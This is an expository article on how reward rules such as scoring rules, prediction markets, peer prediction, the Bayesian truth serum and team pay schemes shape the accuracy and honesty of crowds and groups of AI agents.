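# Incentive mechanisms for group intelligence: how rewards shape what crowds and groups of AI agents achieve together

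## What a group incentive is, and what it is meant to achieve

A group incentive is a rule that links what each member of a group receives to what the members do or report, and is meant to make the group as a whole perform well. The reward may be money, a prize or reputation, and the group may be a crowd of forecasters, a sales team or a set of AI agents. AI agents are AI systems, today usually language models with tools, that take actions toward a goal over many steps. Designers of group incentives hope for collective intelligence, a group's ability to perform better on a task than its members would alone.

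Paying each member for being right can fail to produce the most accurate group. Suppose a company asks five forecasters to vote on whether its profits will rise next year. The answer depends on four indicators, each equally likely to point up or down, independently of the others. Home demand counts double, three minor indicators count once each, and profits move in the direction of the weighted total. Each forecaster has time to study one indicator and votes the way it points. Home demand points the wrong way only when all three minor indicators point the other way, so a forecaster who studies it is right seven times in eight. A forecaster who studies a minor indicator is right five times in eight. If two forecasters study home demand and the other three study one minor indicator each, their votes give each indicator its true weight. The majority is then always right, although the average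 forecaster is right only 72.5 percent of the time.

Now the company offers $100 to anyone who votes correctly. A forecaster earns $87.50 on average by studying home demand and $62.50 by studying a minor indicator, so the three forecasters on minor indicators switch to home demand. Each forecaster is now right 87.5 percent of the time, and so is the majority, because five people reading the same indicator have no more information than one. The payment has raised the average forecaster's accuracy but lowered the group's.

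Economists would call this outcome an equilibrium, because no member gains by changing strategy alone. It is also herding, in which members copy one another or use the same information, so the group has less information than its size suggests. The five members' perfect record when they spread out was emergent, meaning that it arose from how they interacted and that no member had such a record alone.

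Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, simulated this kind of vote with up to 10,000 indicators. Under a fixed reward for a correct prediction, almost all members ended up watching the most important indicator. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, used a related model to test each combination of two payment rules and two ways of learning. The combination with the most accurate majority also had the least accurate individuals. Some proposed remedies pay extra for accurate minority views.

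### Two lines of work

Research on collective intelligence goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he assumed a majority vote between two options by voters who are independent and competent, meaning that each is right more often than not. Larger juries are then more reliable, and a huge jury is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a jury of three is right 64.8 percent of the time and a jury of 101 about 98 percent. Much depends on independence, because a hundred more forecasters like the five who all studied home demand would have added nothing, even though those five were competent.

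The best-known case comes from the statistician Francis Galton. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 guesses and reported a middle guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and corrected both figures, to a middle guess of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197, which is exactly the mean of all the guesses. Galton also noted that the fee "deterred practical joking" and that the hope of a prize made competitors do their best.

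Lu Hong and Scott Page extended the subject from pooling guesses to solving problems. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they described conditions under which a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individual performers. The best performers may resemble one another and get stuck at the same solution. Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, in increasing order of value. One person can turn a into b and c into d, but cannot improve b. A second person can only turn b into c. Starting from a, two people like the first stop at b, while the first and second taking turns reach d.

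Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes most of what it concludes, because it takes for granted that no solver ever makes a solution worse and that somebody can always improve on any solution short of the best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had already called the original arguments "fundamentally flawed" in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. "Diversity trumps ability" therefore fails as a general claim, but it is still true that Ben is worth adding because he can go on from where Ana stops.

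Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, begins with people who have reasons to hide what they know. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) traces it to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. More broadly, a mechanism is the rules that turn members' reports or actions into a group outcome and into rewards. In 1972 Hurwicz added the notion of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each member does best under it by reporting honestly or acting as the designer wants. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the strict version for honest reports:

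uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is what member i privately knows, θ₋ᵢ is what the others report, F is the rule that picks the outcome, and uᵢ is the value of that outcome to member i. The inequality must hold for every false report θᵢ′ and every θ₋ᵢ. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best on average over what the others may know. Novikov also describes a parallel Soviet school, which V. N. Burkov founded in 1969 to study how a governing body should plan and reward its subordinates' work. At first neither school cited the other.

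Worthwhile trades can fail when people gain by misstating what something is worth to them. In the Academy's example, Erika may sell a piano to Peter, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by offering less than it is worth to him. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika, so some worthwhile sales never happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism that leaves both sides free to refuse can capture all the gains from trade.

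### The error of an average

For numerical estimates, an exact identity links the members' errors to the group's. If x̄ is the average of the estimates xᵢ and T is the true value, then

(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem, with "diversity" meaning the variance. Suppose a crate weighs 100 kilograms and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average guess is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The squared errors of the individual guesses are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances of the guesses from 105 are 625, 25 and 400. Their average, 350, is the variance, and subtracting it from 375 gives 25.

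Because variance is never negative, the average estimate's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average estimate can still be less accurate than most members' estimates. The identity also doesn't show that more diversity lowers the group's error, though people often read it that way. Nobre and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* that the two terms on the right aren't independent, because changing the estimates changes both. The table shows what happens when some of the same three people change their guesses.

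| Guesses (true weight 100) | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 80, 110, 155 | 115 | 1,175 | 950 | 225 |
| 80, 110, 110 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 105, 105, 105 | 105 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

When the last person moves from 125 to 155, diversity nearly triples and the group's squared error grows ninefold. Moving to 110 instead cuts diversity and makes the group exactly right. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page said that a large collective error requires low diversity, which is false, as the second row shows. But in *The Diversity Bonus*, Page warned against picking the most diverse forecasters, since their average error would have to be even higher than their diversity. Nobre and Fontanari asked 105 students how many candies a jar held, drew 10,000 random subgroups at each of several sizes,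 and found almost no correlation between a subgroup's diversity and its error.

The bottom row matters most for incentives. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) restates the identity in terms of changes, so that the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. If the three people talk and all settle on 105, their average squared error drops from 375 to 25, but the group's estimate stays the same. A sponsor who pays for individual accuracy would pay much more after that conversation without getting a better group estimate.

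### Effort, honesty and spread

A group incentive may have to get members to put in effort, report honestly, and spread their attention or methods in a useful way. A scheme that achieves one of these aims can undermine another.

Free-riding threatens effort. A free-rider contributes less than the group needs but shares in what the others produce. Suppose the company scraps its individual payments and gives all five forecasters $100 each whenever the majority is right. They spread out across the indicators again and collect every time. Then one of those on a minor indicator stops studying and tosses a coin instead. The majority's accuracy falls to 87.5 percent, which costs the idler $12.50 on average and the other four $50 between them. If studying took $20 worth of the idler's time, the idler comes out $7.50 ahead on average. Team pay schemes try to make the idler bear the $50 loss to the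 others.

Members who have done the work may still misreport what they found. Peter and Erika do so separately, and the Academy gives the example of people who understate how much a joint project benefits them so that they can contribute less to it. Economists and statisticians have devised payments that make honesty the best choice for a member acting alone, both for forecasts that events later settle and for reports that nobody can check. Collusion is harder to stop. Members collude when they coordinate to benefit themselves against the designer's purpose, with or without an explicit agreement. An equilibrium only has to withstand departures by one member at a time, so a mechanism can deter each member from lying alone but fail when two lie together. For example, if a website pays reviewers when their ratings match, they can all give five stars without opening the product.

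Even when everyone reports honestly, the group's estimate may be less accurate than it could be. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, considers forecasters who share some of their evidence. Suppose ten people estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, and their only evidence is ten flips that all of them see and ten more that each sees privately. An honest estimate gives the shared flips half the weight, so the average does too. Yet the shared flips are only 10 of the 110 that the group has seen, so they should get one eleventh of the weight. The mismatch grows with the crowd, since a hundred honest forecasters would still give half the weight to 10 flips out of 1,010. Peker proposes paying everyone for the accuracy of the average, which gives forecasters a reason to lean toward their private flips. *The Wisdom of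 Competitive Crowds* similarly finds that when a prize goes to the closest forecast, competitors exaggerate their private information, and their average is more accurate than that of a truthful crowd. A designer therefore has to decide whether to aim for honest individual reports or an accurate group estimate, because the payments that serve the two can differ.

Herding threatens the spread of attention even when people are diligent and sincere, as the five forecasters who crowded onto home demand were. It also arises when people decide in turn. Agents rewarded only for their own accuracy tend to follow earlier decisions, according to *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022), and early errors can leave later agents less accurate than they would have been alone. The same paper warns against rewarding difference for its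 own sake. Where being wrong carries no penalty, as in much political punditry, people have more reason to find a unique opinion than a true one. A shared bonus would keep the five forecasters spread out, since anyone who moved to home demand would make the majority less reliable and the bonus rarer. However, the shared bonus also made the coin toss profitable.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

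A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, and it can rule out whole classes of schemes at once, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's did for the piano. But a proof can't show whether the assumptions hold in a particular case, such as whether the voters on an actual jury are independent. Simulations can handle models too complicated for proof, but their results follow from the rules that the programmer wrote down, some of which have little justification. Hong and colleagues, for example, had to decide how often a member who copies another's method makes a mistake, and picked 5 percent. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can assign payment rules to people at random and so trace a difference in results to the rule. They can also control what each person knows, as Peker did by showing subjects sequences of coin flips. But the stakes are usually small, the sessions short and the task artificial.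 Field records cover people with real stakes and real expertise, sometimes over years, and include tricks that no designer foresaw, but they seldom come with a comparison group. The butchers and farmers at Plymouth guessed well, but nobody reran the contest with free tickets and no prize, so we can't tell how much the sixpence contributed to the result.

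## Theory: paying people to reveal what they know

The easiest forecasts to pay for are those that events later settle, such as whether it will rain on Tuesday. A sponsor can then use a proper scoring rule, a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states the true belief. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, give the strict condition:

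Σ pᵢFᵢ(p) > Σ pᵢFᵢ(r) for every r ≠ p

Here p is the list of probabilities the forecaster believes, r is any other list the forecaster might report, and Fᵢ is the payment if outcome i occurs.

Some simple payment rules fail this test. Suppose a sponsor pays $100 times the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, and says so, expects to earn 0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30 = $58. Claiming to be certain of rain would earn $100 seven times in ten, or $70 on average, so the rule encourages forecasters to claim certainty they don't have.

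The quadratic rule, or Brier score, avoids this. It charges the square of the distance between the forecast r and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when r = p. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The expected payment is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope in r is (p − r)/(r(1 − r)). The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the best report is again p.

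The quadratic rule's penalty never exceeds 1, but under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives rain a probability of zero owes an infinite sum if it rains. However, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule, up to scale and a constant, that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

A proper scoring rule can still give weak incentives. At $100 per unit of quadratic penalty, a forecaster who says 60 percent while believing 70 loses on average only $1 more than by reporting honestly. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50 percent pays $25. If research would show that the chance is either 30 or 70 percent, the expected penalty falls to $21, so the research is worth doing only if it costs less than $4. A sponsor who wants more effort has to raise the $100 rate.

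All of this assumes that pay rises with the score, which isn't true when only the best forecaster wins a prize. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that rain has a 70 percent chance, and $100 goes to the lowest penalty, with ties splitting the money. If all ten report 70 percent, each collects $10. A forecaster who reports 71 percent beats the other nine whenever it rains, which is worth $70 on average. Even reporting 69 percent is worth $30, because it wins whenever it doesn't rain. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the same incentive in tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus, where the top few places earned money. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* found that the crowd's average may remain accurate despite such exaggeration, or even become more accurate because of it, but an individual report can't be trusted to show what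 the forecaster believes.

Averaging scores over questions that forecasters choose can also discourage them from revealing what they know. Suppose a forecaster with an average quadratic penalty of 0.09 knows that an event has exactly a 30 percent chance. Reporting that probability carries an expected penalty of 0.21, so the forecaster does better to skip the question. A forecast of 40 percent would worsen the average whatever happened, because its smallest possible penalty is 0.16.

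Adding up scores relative to other forecasters' has the opposite effect. The squared error of the crowd's average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of its members, so anyone can score at least as well as the average member by copying that forecast on every question, without knowing anything. Sempere and Lawsen add that this copying makes the published average slow to respond to news. Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to withhold their evidence, which may be why most forecasts on the website Good Judgment Open have a blank comment.

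### A market that pays for improvements

Copying would earn nothing if the sponsor paid only for changes that improved the group's forecast. The economist Robin Hanson designed such a payment, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The sponsor runs an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade shares in each possible outcome. A share pays $1 if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. If traders hold qᵢ shares in outcome i, the rule sets a cost function and prices:

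C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

priceᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). Prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as the group's probabilities. The sponsor chooses the positive number b, and a larger b makes each share move the price less.

Take b = 100 and two outcomes, rain and no rain. Before anyone trades, both holdings are zero, C is 100 ln 2 = 69.31, and each price is 0.5. A trader who wants to move the price of rain to 0.7 must buy 84.73 rain shares. This raises C to 120.40, so the shares cost $51.08. If it rains, the shares pay $84.73 and the trader gains $33.65. If it stays dry, the trader loses the $51.08. These two results equal 100 ln(0.7/0.5) and 100 ln(0.3/0.5), the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) observes that each trader in effect faces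 a logarithmic scoring rule. The table shows the consequences for a trader who believes rain has a 70 percent chance.

| New price of rain | Result if it rains | Result if it stays dry | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no trade) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.6 | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | +$6.07 |
| 0.7 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | +$8.23 |
| 0.8 | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | +$5.41 |

The sponsor's bill doesn't grow with the number of traders. Each trader collects the score of the new price minus the score of the old one, so the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the total as b ln(closing price/opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurred. The closing price can't exceed 1, and with n outcomes the opening price is normally 1/n, so the sponsor loses at most b ln n, or $69.31 here. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*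 (2016) notes that such a limit holds even if the traders are perfectly informed.

A smaller b saves the sponsor money but gives traders less reason to do research. With b = 10 the sponsor risks only $6.93, but the trader in the table would expect to make 82 cents, hardly enough to pay for the satellite pictures. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) studies how to adjust a market's sensitivity during trading.

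The argument for honesty assumes a trader who trades once and has nothing else at stake. Someone who can choose when to trade may do better by waiting. Suppose two departments are each building half of a product, which will ship on time only if both have picked the same technical standard. Each independently picks standard A with probability 60 percent and standard B otherwise, and knows only its own choice. A department that picked A therefore puts the chance of a match at 0.6, and one that picked B puts it at 0.4. With b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5, a department that moves the price to its own estimate earns $2.01 on average.

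But that move reveals the department's choice. The other department then knows the outcome for certain and makes $67.30 on average by moving the price the rest of the way. Each therefore has a reason to withhold its information until just before the market closes. When traders' evidence overlaps, they have a reason to trade early instead, because whoever trades first collects the reward for what they both know.

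A department that can trade twice may do better still by lying. Suppose it picked A but moves the price to 0.4, as though it had picked B. If the other department believes this, it will push the price to 0.01 when the standards match or to 0.99 when they don't. The first department then moves the price to the opposite extreme and makes at least $437 overall, most of it from the other department, since the sponsor's loss is capped. Traders who expected such lies would ignore early prices, and the market would pool less of what they knew.

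Traders can also mislead one another outside the market. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll by a group called Delphi Analytica that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. A share in Stabenow's re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Someone who planted a fake poll could bet against the swing, although the political scientist Michael McDonald thought mischief was the more likely motive in this case.

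### When nobody can check the answer

Restaurant reviews, essay grades and opinions of a new product can't be checked against a later outcome, so the sponsor has only the reports to go on. Peer prediction pays for each report according to how it relates to other members' reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) introduced the method through a new use of proper scoring rules. Each rater reports only what they observed. The system works out what a person with that observation should believe about another rater's report, then scores that belief against what the other rater actually reports.

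Suppose two people eat at the same restaurant, and both like the meal 40 percent of the time and both dislike it 30 percent of the time. They disagree the other 30 percent of the time, and each is equally likely to be the one who liked it. These figures come from an example in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). A diner who liked the meal should think the other liked it with probability 0.40/0.55, or 73 percent. For a diner who disliked it, that probability is 0.15/0.45, or 33 percent. If the sponsor pays each diner $10 minus $10 times the quadratic penalty on the implied belief, the payments are as follows.

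| Diner's report | Pay if the other reports "good" | Pay if the other reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $9.26 | $4.71 |
| "Bad" | $5.56 | $8.89 |

If the other diner is honest, someone who liked the meal expects $8.02 for writing "good" and $6.46 for writing "bad". Someone who disliked it expects $7.78 for "bad" and $6.23 for "good". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though the sponsor never learns whether the food was good. However, the sponsor must know in advance how often diners agree, which Cvitanić and colleagues consider unrealistic. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement: asking people to predict one another's answers, or giving each person many similar questions.

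A worse problem is that diners can earn more by agreeing on a fixed answer than by reporting honestly. If both always write "good" without tasting anything, each collects $9.26, and if both always write "bad", each collects $8.89. Honest diners average $7.91. Both strategies are equilibria, because a diner who deviated alone would get only $5.56 in the first case and $4.71 in the second. Economists call such equilibria uninformative because the reports don't depend on what the raters observed.

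Redesigning the payments doesn't remove the problem. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for the case of two raters, one question and two possible answers. In that case, any scheme that asks only for the answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. People who would have told the truth without payment might therefore learn to stop. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a modified scheme in which honesty pays better than any other equilibrium, but its designer must fully know what the raters believe beforehand.

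### Asking what other people will say

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, drops the requirement that the designer know how answers are related. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the crowd will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k then receives

ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the share of the crowd that gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The first term pays for an answer that turns out more common than people predicted. The sum is a logarithmic scoring rule for the prediction, and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right.

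Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city. If 35 percent answer "no" when the crowd predicted 25 percent, each "no" earns ln(35/25) = 0.34 and each "yes" earns ln(65/75) = −0.14. "No" wins because it is "surprisingly popular", or more common than the crowd predicted, even though most people answered "yes".

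Honesty raises a person's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no will expect more noes than a yes-voter does, and so will expect the crowd to underestimate how many people answer no. Prelec showed that honesty is an equilibrium if the crowd is very large and its members start from the same beliefs, which the designer needn't know. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that the extra question is essential, because a designer who doesn't know those beliefs can't make honesty an equilibrium from the answers to a single question alone. They also show that honest respondents' scores rank them by how much probability they placed on the truth, so the sponsor can identify the experts without knowing the right answer.

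*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to pick the crowd's answer. In a hypothetical version of the Philadelphia question, 60 percent of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90 percent would if it were yes. People who know these figures, but not the answer, will predict a share of yeses somewhere between the two. The true answer is no, so the actual share is 60 percent. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, and the method picks it. Weighting votes by confidence still gave the wrong answer to the Philadelphia question, because people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

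Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote, and 48 percent fewer on state capitals alone. The improvement came from how the answer was chosen, so it doesn't show that truth-serum payments make people honest. The method also can't correct a crowd whose evidence favors the wrong answer. Payments could matter once people care which answer wins, because a respondent can help an answer by falsely predicting that few others will choose it, and the truth serum pays less for false predictions.

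People can still agree blindly. If everyone answers yes and predicts that everyone will, actual and predicted shares are equal and everybody scores zero. An honest crowd earns a positive total when α is below 1. At α = 1 the crowd's scores always add up to zero, so a sponsor needs no outside money, but the members also lose nothing as a group by agreeing to skip the work. The truth serum also needs a very large crowd, which is a problem when only three students can grade each essay. A later version works for small groups, but *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that blind agreement earns the maximum possible reward under it.

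### Using several questions to catch blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own scheme gives each rater several similar items. It pays two raters for agreeing on a shared item and subtracts how often they would be expected to agree anyway, which it estimates from their reports on other items. The honest diners agree about the same restaurant 70 percent of the time, and their reports on two different restaurants match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5 percent of the time. At $10 per unit, each earns an average of $10 × (0.70 − 0.505) = $1.95. Two diners who always write "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0, because their reports on different restaurants match as often as their reports on the same one. Two who toss coins also average zero.

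Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more, even when raters differ in ability and treat different items differently. They assume that each question has two possible answers, that a rater who tries is right at least half the time, and that raters don't know who else is rating the same items. The incentive weakens when nearly all items are alike. If raters are right with probability p and a share h of the items is good, the average reward is 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h), though the paper's printed formula omits the factor of 2. For raters who are right 90 percent of the time, the reward falls from 0.32 when half the items are good to 0.06 when 95 percent are. A sponsor looking for rare violent images, for example, would have to scale up the payments to make careful checking worthwhile.

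The scheme can also fail when there are more than two possible answers. On a five-point scale, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 has reason to expect more 2s than usual from others. Two graders can therefore gain by both writing 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses and found that the condition that rules out such gains held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

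Their remedy, correlated agreement, counts two different answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance. For answers i and j, let

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

The first term is the probability that the two raters observe i and j on the same item, and the second is the probability that they observe them on different items. The scheme gives a pair of reports on the same item 1 point if its Δ is positive and 0 otherwise, and again subtracts the points that a pair of reports on different items would get. The expected payment is then a sum of Δ values, each multiplied by 0 or 1. When both raters are honest, the sum includes every positive Δ and no negative one, so no other pair of strategies can pay more. A rater who gives the same answer to everything earns zero on average, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero.

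Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. It is slightly weaker than making honesty the unique best choice, because if "ape" and "monkey" tend to occur with the same answers, a rater can write "ape" for both without losing anything. The designer must also know which pairs of answers go together, or estimate this from many reports. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) strengthens the guarantee by making honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, with a fixed number of questions.

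These guarantees hold against some coordinated lies. Raters who agree to always write "good" earn nothing, and under correlated agreement, raters can't earn more by jointly misreporting what they tasted than by telling the truth. If they all swapped the two labels, they would earn the same as honest raters.

Raters can still beat the scheme by coordinating on something other than the food. Suppose the diners write "good" for every restaurant whose name begins with a letter from A to M, and half the names do. They always agree about the same restaurant and agree half the time about different ones, so each earns $5.00 instead of $1.95, without eating anywhere. Shuffling the restaurants doesn't help, because each keeps its name. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by their length, and note that the models in the literature assumed raters wouldn't use such strategies.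 Correlated agreement is safe only if raters earn more by reporting the quality the sponsor cares about than by reporting any other feature they could use.

One response is to check some reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate raters, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended them in a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer Prediction Makes Things Worse*. The case for checks is strong when raters can agree by using an easy shared feature, because two students who both grade by length can produce exactly the same pattern of grades as two excellent judges of writing.

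## Theory: paying members of a team for effort and contribution

An employer can often measure what a group produces together, such as a computer program or a month's sales, more easily than any one member's part in it. Suppose five people write software and share the proceeds equally. A member who puts in effort e adds e thousand dollars to the proceeds, at a cost in time and trouble of e²/2 thousand dollars. The team does best if each member chooses e = 1, which maximizes e − e²/2. The proceeds are then $5,000, and each member receives $1,000 for $500 worth of effort.

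But each member keeps only a fifth of what their extra effort brings in. When n members share equally, each chooses e to maximize

e/n − e²/2

and the best choice is 1/n. In a team of five, everyone therefore stops at 0.2. The proceeds fall to $1,000, and each member receives $200 for $20 worth of effort, a net gain of $180 instead of $500.

Predicted effort approaches zero only as the team grows, so *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) overstates the outcome by calling it "universal shirking". The paper proposes loyalty as a remedy. If each of the five members counted a teammate's dollar as worth 50 cents of their own, effort would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A designer of AI agents could write this weight into the agents' rewards, while an employer can only encourage it. More loyal members also worked harder in the paper's simulations, which covered 3,125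 combinations of settings, but that result mostly reflects the preferences Yu and Pant gave them.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) that no way of dividing a team's proceeds makes efficient effort an equilibrium if pay depends only on the team's total output and the budget balances, meaning that the members share everything they produce and receive no outside money.

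*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, fills in the proof. Suppose all five software writers put in an effort of 1, and one considers cutting back to 0.99. The proceeds would fall by $10, and the slacker would save $9.95 worth of effort. To deter this, the slacker's pay must fall by at least $9.95. Since nobody can tell who slacked, all five must face a cut that large, so total pay must fall by at least $49.75. But under budget balance it can fall by only $10. The argument also covers pay that jumps at a target, such as a bonus for reaching $5,000.

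It assumes that members care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes reach efficient effort with a "massacre" contract. If the proceeds are too low, everyone pays a heavy fine except one randomly chosen member, who collects the money. The budget balances because that member gains what the others lose, but the gamble deters people who dislike risk more than its average cost alone would.

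### Letting an outsider keep the money

Team members can be given an incentive to make the efficient effort if the team's proceeds can go to an outsider. In Holmström's scheme, each of the five members receives $1,000 if the proceeds reach $5,000, and otherwise an outsider takes everything. A member who cut effort from 1 to 0.99 would save $9.95 in effort costs but lose $1,000.

It is then an equilibrium for everyone to make full effort, but Novikov notes that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing. If the other four do nothing, a member would have to produce the whole $5,000 alone, at a cost of $12,500, to earn $1,000. Uneven efforts can also be an equilibrium. If four members put in 1.1 and the fifth puts in 0.6, the team just reaches the target, and no member gains by changing their own effort.

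The team needs the outsider because members who fell $10 short would rather share $4,990 than destroy it. But Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) objected in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that the outsider may profit from making the team fail. An outsider who earns nothing when the team succeeds could pay one member $2,000 to fall $10 short, and keep $2,990. The other four would do their full share of the work and receive no pay. Lowering the members' pay to $600 each would give the outsider $2,000 when the team succeeds, but the outsider would still collect more than twice as much from a near miss. Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason firms use supervisors more often than such schemes.

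Members who have watched one another work might be able to reveal who shirked. Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, therefore allowed pay to depend on members' public reports as well as on the total. An outsider still didn't let the team sustain any effort levels that it couldn't sustain without one. Bull assumed that a secret deal between the outsider and a member can depend on the same reports. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström had assumed that it can't, and reached the opposite conclusion. Whether an outsider helps therefore depends on which secret deals people can enforce.

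Supervision avoids the problem if it reveals what each member did. The employer can then pay each member the cost of the planned effort plus a small bonus, and nothing for any other effort. Following the plan is best for each member whatever the others do. Novikov reports that this also holds for groups of members acting together, but that when one member's work affects another's costs, it holds only if pay depends on everyone's actions.

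### Charging members for the harm they do to others

A team also has to make joint choices, and often only the members know what each option is worth to them. Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known scheme for such choices. The group picks the option with the highest total reported value, and each member pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because that member takes part.

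Suppose three members must choose between two projects. Member 1 values project A at $10, while members 2 and 3 value project B at $6 and $2. Neither project is worth anything to those who prefer the other. Project A wins by $10 to $8. Without member 1, project B would have won and given the others $8 of value, so member 1 pays $8 and comes out $2 ahead. Members 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them. In general, member i pays

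tᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

where vⱼ(x) is the value that member j reports for option x, and x* is the winning option.

Under this rule, a member's net gain equals the total value of the winning option to everyone, using the values the others report, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Each member therefore wants the option with the highest total to win, and reporting honestly brings that about. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, note that members also don't need to spend anything on finding out what the others will report. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid is a special case of this rule.

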